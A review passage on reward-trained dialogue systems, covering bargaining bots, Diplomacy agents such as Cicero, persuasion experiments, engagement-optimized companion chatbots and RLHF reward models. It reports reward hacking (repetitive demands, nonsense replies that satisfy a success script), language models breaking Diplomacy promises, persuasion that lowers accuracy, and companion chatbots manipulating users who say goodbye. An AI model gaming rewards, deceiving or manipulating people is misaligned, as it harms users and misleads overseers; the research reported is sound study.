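In the bargaining game, a model that learned word by word averaged 7.61 points against a simulated partner, even though it used only five different messages across all the test scenarios. It had learned that repeatedly demanding the hat and the ball made the partner give in. It became this repetitive despite one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates, the same ratio Lewis and colleagues used. A latent-action model averaged nearly as much, 7.27 points, with 202 different messages. It also stayed better at predicting human text.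 Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.35 to 6.14, while the word-by-word model's rose from 5.23 to 8.23.

The contrast was greater on MultiWoz, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking trains. A script counted a conversation as successful if the system's replies gave all the requested information. Both methods raised the success rate to about 79%, close to the 82% that human replies achieve. But the word-by-word model did so by stringing together train numbers and days in nonsensical sentences, and its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. The latent-action model's replies stayed readable, and its perplexity rose only to 5.22.

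Zhao and colleagues show that a reward can improve a system's choices without ruining its English, but not that people would like the result. In the bargaining task, the system's partner was a program, and on MultiWoz the users' lines came from previously recorded conversations and stayed the same whatever the system wrote. Nobody could walk away, and walking away had undone the gains in the earlier experiment.

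### Why practice between programs does not produce English

Diplomacy is a harder test of negotiation. Seven players control the European powers around the time of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once, and no promise is binding. A unit can support another player's unit, so allies can advance where a lone player would be stuck.

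Self-play worked in Go because Go is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, self-play with enough computing power leads to a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. There is no such guarantee when players must cooperate, because cooperation depends on shared conventions. Suppose two programs need a way to ask for support in attacking Belgium. An English sentence and "zq7" would earn them the same score, as long as both programs used the message the same way, and there are vastly more possible private codes than human languages. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, conclude that a program trained from scratch by self-play "would almost certainly not converge to using English".

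The same problem arises in no-press Diplomacy, where players send no messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. A program called DORA learned by self-play from scratch and became superhuman at a two-player version of the game. In the full game against people, it averaged only 13% of the points, slightly below an equal one-seventh share. Starting the training from a network that imitated people helped little, because the program's play drifted away from human conventions as training went on. In matches among a mixed group of programs, that version averaged 15%, compared with 13% for DORA.

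In human-regularized self-play, Bakhtin and colleagues' solution, each player maximizes its expected score throughout training, minus a KL penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from a model that imitates human moves. Unlike the penalty on a chatbot, this one applies to the program's model of the other players as well as to its own play. Under the best policy, each move's probability is proportional to its human probability times e^(Q/λ), where Q is the expected score from that move. Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once in ten, and B is worth an extra tenth of the total points. The formula gives B a probability of 23% when λ is 0.1 and more than 99.9% when λ is 0.01.

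Real players differ in how far they depart from habit to gain an advantage, so the method draws each player's λ from a range of values. The program itself plays with a very low λ, so it looks for the strongest response to players it expects to behave roughly like people.

The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The bots averaged 27% and 26% of the points, the two highest averages among participants who played more than two games. The margins of error were too wide to show that the bots were better than the best humans.

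Another program in the tournament had trained only against fixed imitations of people, much as the bargaining model had trained against its frozen partner. It averaged 23%. The gap was clearer in the matches among programs, where it averaged 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%. Bakhtin and colleagues think this kind of training teaches a program to rely on blunders that the imitations make and people mostly don't. If they are right, the bargaining model's stubbornness was an example of a more general problem with training against fixed partners.

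### What Cicero learned from rewards and what it copied

Meta's Cicero (2022) added conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes a system that used different methods to choose its strategy and to write its messages.

Cicero learned its strategy by reinforcement learning, judging positions and choosing moves in self-play games without messages, with a penalty for departing from human play. Simulating all the conversations would have taken far too much computation. But the moves in recorded human games already reflect what the players said to each other, as when two allies attack the same neighbor. The researchers therefore tied the self-play to the joint pattern of all seven players' moves in those games, so that it kept some of the coordination that the players' conversations had produced.

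A language model with 2.7 billion parameters learned to write messages by imitation, training to predict 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. The researchers labeled each message with an *intent*, the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. The model learned to write messages that fit a given intent, which the strategy part supplied during a game. If the plan was to take Bulgaria with a neighbor's help, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board.

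A set of filters then removed bad messages. Sixteen classifiers detected nonsense, catching 83% of it in a small test. Another filter dropped messages that didn't fit the intent. A third estimated how the other players would react to each message and dropped any message that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one that told the target of an attack where it would come.

The messages Cicero received also affected its moves. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, had proposed a truce to England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. If England refused, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first.

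No success signal changed the parameters of Cicero's language model. Winning influenced the messages only through the choice of intent and the filter that estimated each message's effect on the score. This kept its English from degrading, but Cicero could not learn from its results that one way of asking for help worked better than another. It also did not consider how a message might affect another player's trust later in the game.

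Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The other players did not know that a program was taking part. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the program to attack it.

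### Strategy or conversation?

The league result does not show how much the talking helped. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked into this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* with 24 new games in which people knew they were playing with programs. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Supply centers are better evidence. Cicero averaged more of them than humans did with each of the seven powers, though barely more with Italy.

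To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talks began. An attempt succeeded if one player suggested a move that wasn't in the other's plan and the other then made it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. The software that picked out these cases from the messages made mistakes, but its error rates would have had to differ greatly between people and Cicero to produce a gap this large.

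Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the talking copies used full English, some could exchange only information about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best condition added only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This is strong evidence that Cicero did not need conversation to beat copies of itself, but weaker evidence about games with people, who might punish a player for sending nonsense.

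Players also misjudged Cicero's honesty. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Yet by the researchers' automatic count, Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. Players could usually tell which of the others were programs, and they may have trusted and followed Cicero less for that reason. Prejudice against programs, rather than a lack of skill, could therefore explain some of the gap in persuasion.

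Language models have since become good enough to play Diplomacy without being trained on it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, and let them negotiate in English. Even models with 24 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2025, could finish a game. When each model played France against six copies of one small model, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score. Pretraining had already given these models English and some knowledge of how people bargain, whereas Cicero's designers had to use millions of messages from the game to supply this.

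Changing the prompt alone made a large difference. One small model won 3 of 10 games with a basic prompt and 9 of 10 with one that urged it to attack. The opponents were weak, though, so these results can't be compared with Cicero's results against people.

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages and check whether the next moves kept them. By this measure, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke promises to support another player's unit most often, at least 65% of the time. Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes rather than betrayals, because the models often wrote invalid orders and the check counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Nobody had rewarded these models for winning at Diplomacy, so a model's moves can contradict its messages even without a success signal from the game.

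Among language-model agents for Diplomacy, Richelieu learned through self-play, and DipLLM needed only a little fine-tuning. Another group had language models play Settlers of Catan without training. In a 2025 study of simple repeated games, models did well when the game rewarded self-interest but struggled to coordinate, though better prompts helped. Self-play from scratch also fails when players must coordinate.

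### Selecting replies that change opinions

A board game has a built-in score, but researchers have to measure persuasion, for example by asking for someone's opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 people in Britain in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Language models tried to persuade people on political issues in conversations of two to ten turns. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

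Part of the project tested whether a model could learn from these results. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, based on GPT-4o, to predict how much the person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. This turned one score per conversation into a score for every reply. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change. The persuading model never changed, so this was best-of-n sampling, not reinforcement learning. For the same reason, the model couldn't drift into a private language.

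With two open Llama 3.1 models from Meta, the method increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 points. For the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A conversation may have succeeded because the person was easy to convince, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model its weak replies as well as its strong ones. The reward model, by contrast, could compare several replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

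The gain for the commercial models was much smaller, about 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the best reply differs less from the average one. If the predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so halving the standard deviation halves the benefit of choosing the best reply.

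Choosing persuasive replies also made the open models less accurate. The share of their factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion. The replies that the reward model scored as persuasive tended to contain more claims. Across the study's eight prompting strategies, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

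False claims did not seem to make the model more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods were more likely a by-product of making more claims, and a reward based only on opinions did not penalize them.

An instruction could increase persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. It also caused a larger drop in accuracy for some models. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Pushing a model to persuade can therefore make it less accurate even without training on a score, if nothing requires it to be accurate.

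### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. It used several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and trained none of them on persuasion results. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text with either a person or a model and did not know which.

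The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The models still beat them by 4.1 points.

When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at about 50 words per message and one message every minute and a half, the models no longer did better than the coached debaters. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the amount of information a model can deliver. The experiment supports this well, but it changed message length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. The rules also kept the debaters from saving time by pasting in prepared text or typing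 while waiting for a reply.

Accuracy again mattered little for persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Adding listeners' ratings to the reward would therefore probably do little to discourage false claims.

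People can report a new opinion on a survey without acting on it, so the researchers also measured donations. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and those who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more. The amounts were small and came from a bonus participants had just received, so the result may not hold for larger gifts.

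In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new choice participants made about four and a half months later.

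An opinion measured right after a conversation is a convenient reward for training, but most of the change measured here had faded within a year. Measuring the lasting change instead would delay each score by months, and that change is so small that telling a good reply from a bad one would take a great many conversations.

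## Open-ended chatbots trained on ratings and engagement

A chat about someone's pets has no outcome to check, whereas a negotiation ends with a score and a survey can measure persuasion. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups trained chatbots for this kind of open-ended conversation using rewards based on ratings, signs of enjoyment in what users typed, or how long users stayed.

### MILABOT: choosing among 22 sub-models

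In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for universities to build a "socialbot" that people could chat with through Amazon's Echo speakers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the entry from Montreal. It had 22 sub-models that could each propose a reply. Some filled in templates, some looked up facts, and others used neural networks to find or write replies. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits" and "bye doggie".

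Fixed rules answered a few questions, such as what the bot's name was. Otherwise, a neural network scored each candidate reply using 1,458 features of the reply and the conversation. Reinforcement learning changed only this network, so it couldn't damage the bot's English or help when all the candidates were bad.

The network first learned from about 200,000 ratings by paid workers, who judged how appropriate single replies were. The researchers then tried several ways to train it further. The most direct used the scores from 1 to 5 that users could give at the end of a conversation. For a conversation of T turns with a score of R, each reply earned

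reward = 0 if the user's next remark was negative, otherwise R / T

In a 20-turn conversation with a score of 4, for example, most replies earned 0.2, and a reply that annoyed the user earned nothing. A policy gradient then made the rewarded replies more likely. Earlier versions of MILABOT had chosen these replies, so the algorithm multiplied each update by the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing the reply to the old policy's. Replies that the new policy would rarely choose therefore counted for less.

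The scores were a very noisy signal. The researchers also trained a reward model on about 4,300 rated conversations, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with users' actual scores. One misunderstanding near the end, speech recognition errors or the user's mood could ruin a score. Many dissatisfied users probably left without giving one.

Another method trained the network in a simulation instead of on users' scores. The simulation reduced the conversation to 60 states, which recorded the type of the user's last remark, its sentiment, and whether it was generic. At each step, it picked a real recorded conversation that matched the current state, and the policy chose a reply. The reward, from −2 to +2, was a prediction of how paid workers would rate that reply. Another model then predicted the next state, so the simulation did not have to generate the user's words. The researchers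 tried discount factors of 0.5 and below, which gave later rewards little weight. At 0.5, a reward five turns later counts for 3% of its value.

In the first live test, with about 200 users per policy, the policy from the simulation averaged 3.15 out of 5. Estimates from recorded conversations had ranked the policy trained on users' scores first, but it averaged 2.86, the same as a simple hand-written rule. The simulation policy's 0.29-point lead was significant in a one-sided test but did not last in two later live tests. It averaged 2.92 against 3.06 for the policy trained on users' scores in the first of these, and 3.06 against 3.03 in the second. Neither difference was significant. Serban and colleagues suggest that the later users included fewer children and had higher expectations, but chance could also explain the change. The later tests left out the hand-written rule, so they can't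 show whether either policy was better than it.

### Way Off-Policy: learning from a fixed batch of chats

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues let a neural network choose every word. They first put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They then trained new chatbots on this batch without collecting more conversations, so that they could check each chatbot's behavior before anyone talked to it.

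The reward combined seven signals with similar weights, from 0.12 to 0.16. Two depended on what the chatbot wrote: whether it asked a question, and how close its reply was in meaning to the user's message. The others depended on the user:

- positive sentiment
- a change from negative to positive sentiment
- laughter, counted as the number of times the user typed "ha"
- the number of words the user typed
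- the length of the conversation

As in NJFun, the algorithm estimated a value Q for each action, but here each action was choosing the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The equation for Q uses the highest estimate among the next actions, which causes trouble when the data are fixed. If all 20,000 words were equally good but their estimates had independent errors that followed a bell curve, the highest estimate would be about four standard deviations too high on average, and training would pass this error back to earlier words. A Go program can correct such an error by playing the overrated move and losing, but a chatbot learning from a fixed batch of data can't try the overrated word and see the result.

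The chatbot trained this way asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the limit of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" A KL penalty for departing from a pretrained language model kept the English plausible. The researchers also estimated each future value five times, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and used the lowest estimate to counter overestimation. The chatbots with the penalty became noticeably cheerful and polite.

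Ninety paid workers talked with the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The basic version without a penalty averaged a total of 11.9 out of 35, and the best version with a penalty averaged 14.7. But Jaques and colleagues found no improvement in quality over the pretrained model, which had no reinforcement learning.

The result was worse in a follow-up with about three times as much data, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). The pretrained model averaged 16.0 points, compared with 12.2 for the best chatbot trained on the combined reward and 8.7 for the basic version without a penalty. The chatbots with the penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the pretrained model did. Training had raised these measured signals, but people liked the chatbots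 less, mostly because they repeated themselves. The researchers blame the small batch of data, which may have led the chatbots to stick to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. A version rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.5, still no better than the pretrained model.

Users could also vote individual replies up or down, but they did so too rarely to provide a good training signal. Developers of general chatbots later turned to reward models trained on people's comparisons of replies, and kept the KL penalty.

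### Google's planner for conversations about animals

Google's researchers went back to choosing among candidates in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a planner for conversations about animals on the Google Assistant. Separate programs proposed up to 30 facts, animal sounds, quizzes and questions at a time. The planner picked one and could then add others, and other software merged them into a single reply.

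The planner represented the state x with a neural network's numerical summary of the conversation so far, a numerical summary of the user's last message, and details such as the turn number. It also converted each candidate a into numbers and learned a function Q(x, a) that could score any candidate in any state, including candidates it had never seen. It needed such a function because the candidates kept changing, so it could not learn a separate value for each one.

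Training followed the same principle as NJFun's equation but took the maximum only over the candidates available at the next step. With a discount of 0.95, a reward five steps later keeps 77% of its value, so this planner looked much further ahead than MILABOT. The researchers also tried taking the maximum over all possible lists of numbers, including lists that matched no available reply. They expected this version to overestimate values, as had happened with the fixed batch of chats, and it performed worse with users.

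A dozen paid raters held about 20,000 conversations and scored each chosen item from −3 to 7, so the reward was not a simple success signal. Scoring each item made credit assignment far easier than with one score per conversation, but it required a lot of human work.

In December 2021 and January 2022, the researchers compared eight versions of the planner with a supervised model on real users. The best version made conversations 30% longer. Explicit positive feedback, such as "thank you", rose by 32%, and negative feedback, such as "shut up", fell by 18%. Users also turned down its suggestions more than twice as often. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the planner asking more questions, and say that users who said no often kept talking about animals. The feedback supports this explanation, although explicit feedback was rare. The extra length is weaker evidence that users enjoyed themselves,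 because a question invites another turn whether or not the user is interested. The Assistant also ended a conversation if the planner scored its reply too low, so a planner could have longer conversations just by giving higher scores.

Paid raters had given the version that did best with users 5.2 points, the lowest score of the ten systems they tried, and the version that did worst with users 6.5. The researchers suspect that raters judge each reply by itself and keep talking through awkward moments when a real user would leave.

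Google deployed the best version, but large language models have since made both this design and MILABOT's obsolete. One model can now write about any subject, so developers don't need a separate program for animal sounds or film facts. They can still have that model write several candidate replies and choose among them.

### Chai: rewarding length and retention

Chai Research runs an app where chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 its chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model that the company had fine-tuned on novels because training it on ordinary conversations made it bland. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how they made it more engaging with best-of-n sampling, using a reward model to pick one of four replies.

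The training labels came from ordinary use. One recorded whether the user kept sending messages after a reply, and another recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The researchers trained reward models to predict continuation, the absence of a retry, or both. They then tested each model with a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

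| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%. The margins of error in this column were about 4.5 percentage points, so the differences between continuation and the other two labels are probably real.

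Predicting continuation produced the longest conversations but kept the fewest users of the three. Conversation length was a worse guide than a button that users press when they dislike a reply, even for a company that only wants people to come back. Star ratings lengthened conversations less. About 84% of them were the maximum four stars, and training on them made conversations at most 10% longer.

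Irvine and colleagues saw this method as a first step toward reinforcement learning. Generating four replies to send one takes a lot of compute, and developers now usually train the chatbot itself with the reward model.

### Are longer conversations better?

Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so its success should be measured by whether people keep using it. There is a good case for this, because users are spending their own time, while paid raters may prefer a chatbot that real users find dull, as Google found. Retention is a better measure than conversation length because people decide whether to return once the conversation is over, when a provocative last message has less influence on them. It is also closer to what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, since it is based on what users later did. But people also return to things they wish they could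 give up, and a retention measure counts those visits as successes too.

The evidence that conversation length measures quality is poor. In MILABOT's first test, the policy with the longest conversations averaged 37.5 turns and a rating of 2.86, while the best-rated policy averaged 30.3 turns. Serban and colleagues suspect that some of the extra turns came from frustrated users repeating their questions. In the 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues found that upvoted replies did not come from longer conversations.

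Pang, Roller and colleagues tested several signals in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million replies by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. For each signal, they trained a model to predict how users would respond and used it to choose the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model checked them for bad behavior. Net preference is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

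| Signal used to choose replies | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies joyfully, with 5 or more words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept the conversation going did not make them any better, and it made more of them controversial, perhaps because provoking people gets them to answer. Long answers, another measure of engagement, were a much better signal. Selecting for both long answers and joy gave a similar gain in preference, with fewer controversial and unfriendly replies. The samples seem to have been small, though. The percentages fit about 200 replies per signal, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% would be only seven replies. The crowdworkers also judged conversations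 they had not taken part in.

Companion chatbots raise a more serious worry, that people may stay because they find it hard to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers said goodbye to chatbots on six apps, including Chai, and collected 1,200 responses. They identified six kinds of manipulation, such as ignoring the goodbye or suggesting that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. A reward for getting one more message would favor such replies. But companies can also design companions to act disappointed when users leave, as *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) notes, so the replies alone are not evidence that training on engagement produced them.

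*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots whose behavior was relationship-seeking to varying degrees. People's distress at separation grew with repeated exposure, and those who felt more distress were also more likely to want AI companionship in future. High retention could therefore partly reflect attachment that is unpleasant to break. A follow-up survey, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This is a correlation, and people who are already unhappy or isolated may be more likely to keep using a companion.

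None of these studies compares a companion trained for engagement with the same companion trained on something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks of either the companion Replika or word games, so it could measure only the effect of using a companion. Chai's 30-day experiment had suitable comparison groups, but the researchers measured only how much people used the app.

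## Human comparisons turned into a reward model

MILABOT, Google's planner and the Chai chatbots learned from ratings and signs of engagement. Developers of general assistants instead paid people to compare replies to the same prompt, trained a reward model to predict which reply they would prefer, and trained the assistant to score well with that model. A comparison avoids some of the noise in MILABOT's ratings, because a rater's bad mood affects both replies alike.

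*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned human comparisons into a reward model for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. This is the published method closest to the one behind the first ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant in a similar way.

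### Example replies and rankings

GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so it often continued an instruction instead of following it. When someone asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote more requests for stories. OpenAI therefore hired about 40 contractors to write example replies to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors had also written nearly nine in ten of the prompts, because few customers were sending plain instructions at the time. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples produced a model that usually attempted the task, so its replies were worth comparing.

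The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers. Ranking saves work, since four ranked replies give six pairs and nine give 36. But many pairs from the same ranking share a reply. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model memorized its training data, so they put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training update.

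Contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and a second group, who supplied no training data, agreed on 77%. OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison to save money, so many labels would have been different if someone else had made them.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The reward model was a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 whose last layer gave a single number instead of word probabilities. Training fitted its outputs to the raters' choices, without a target number for any reply. The fitting used a formula that statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons.

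The formula gives each reply a positive strength and assumes that a reply wins in proportion to its share of the total. If the strengths are e^r(A) and e^r(B), where r is the reward model's score, then

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function σ of the difference in scores. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 1 / 1.368, or 73%. If A scores 2 points more, it is 88%.

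Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimize. For each pair with a winner w and a loser l, it is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

Suppose again that A scores 1 point more than B. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater picks A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater picks B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each choice changes the scores. Picking A widens the gap between them with a strength of 0.27, and picking B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If raters pick A 73% of the time, these effects cancel out and the gap stays at 1. The method therefore still works when raters disagree, because disagreement just keeps the scores closer together.

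Adding 10 points to every score would not change any of the predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero at the average score of the example replies the contractors wrote.

In a separate experiment, the researchers split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choices nearly as well as another rater would.

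### Training against the learned score

For the last step, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The model wrote 256,000 replies and the reward model scored each one, which allowed far more practice than contractors could have judged. The learned score also provides a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, since two bad replies seldom get exactly the same score.

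The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the model. The KL penalty, measured from the supervised model, had a weight of 0.02. A reply that became a thousand times more likely than under the supervised model lost 0.02 × ln(1000) ≈ 0.14 points, so the penalty was mild for a reply that raters would clearly prefer.

This training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation and reading comprehension. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward and never fully restored the lost abilities. Mixing in GPT-3's original training task worked better. The mix had eight passages of ordinary text for every reply the model wrote. Lewis and colleagues had mixed human dialogues into their bargaining model's training for a similar reason.

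Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where a reply should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model shows what the rankings and reinforcement learning added better than comparing it with GPT-3, which nobody had trained to follow instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time, a difference of about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so it had not simply learned the quirks of a few people. Reinforcement learning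 with the pretraining mix took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues did not use example replies written by contractors. They started from a 52-billion-parameter model that already behaved roughly as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. In conversations meant to test helpfulness, they picked the better reply. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the *more* harmful reply.

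The first round of data had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. A second round added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmfulness comparisons, and used best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 candidates, to offer better replies. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for how well they wrote, and its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

Reward models are less accurate on replies that are better than those they were trained on. Anthropic's final reward model for online training predicted 74% of human choices between replies from the first round, 70% between replies from the second, and 67% between replies from assistants trained by reinforcement learning. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the early data contained few of them.

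To solve this, the researchers had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest assistants, then trained a new reward model and a new assistant. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons. To check that the gain did not come merely from more data, they trained two assistants on the same number of comparisons, one using only first-round data and the other using an even mixture of all three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

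Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. They explain this by considering a small change of size s in the policy. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the starting model, so it grows as s². The starting model had not yet been optimized for the reward, so the reward grows in proportion to s, and therefore to √KL.

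They conjecture that training in this range mostly shifts the model toward replies it could already give and teaches it few new skills. Best-of-n sampling, which teaches the model nothing new, produces a similar curve. If they are right, the starting model matters more here than the reward.

### When the learned score rises and the true one falls

*Over-optimization* occurs when training against a reward model goes so far that true quality suffers. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained an assistant against the first model and used the second to check its scores. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first rose above the second. The gap probably understates the problem, because the same crowdworkers supplied both halves and any bias they shared would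 distort both scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more directly. Asking people to judge replies at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's reward model instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

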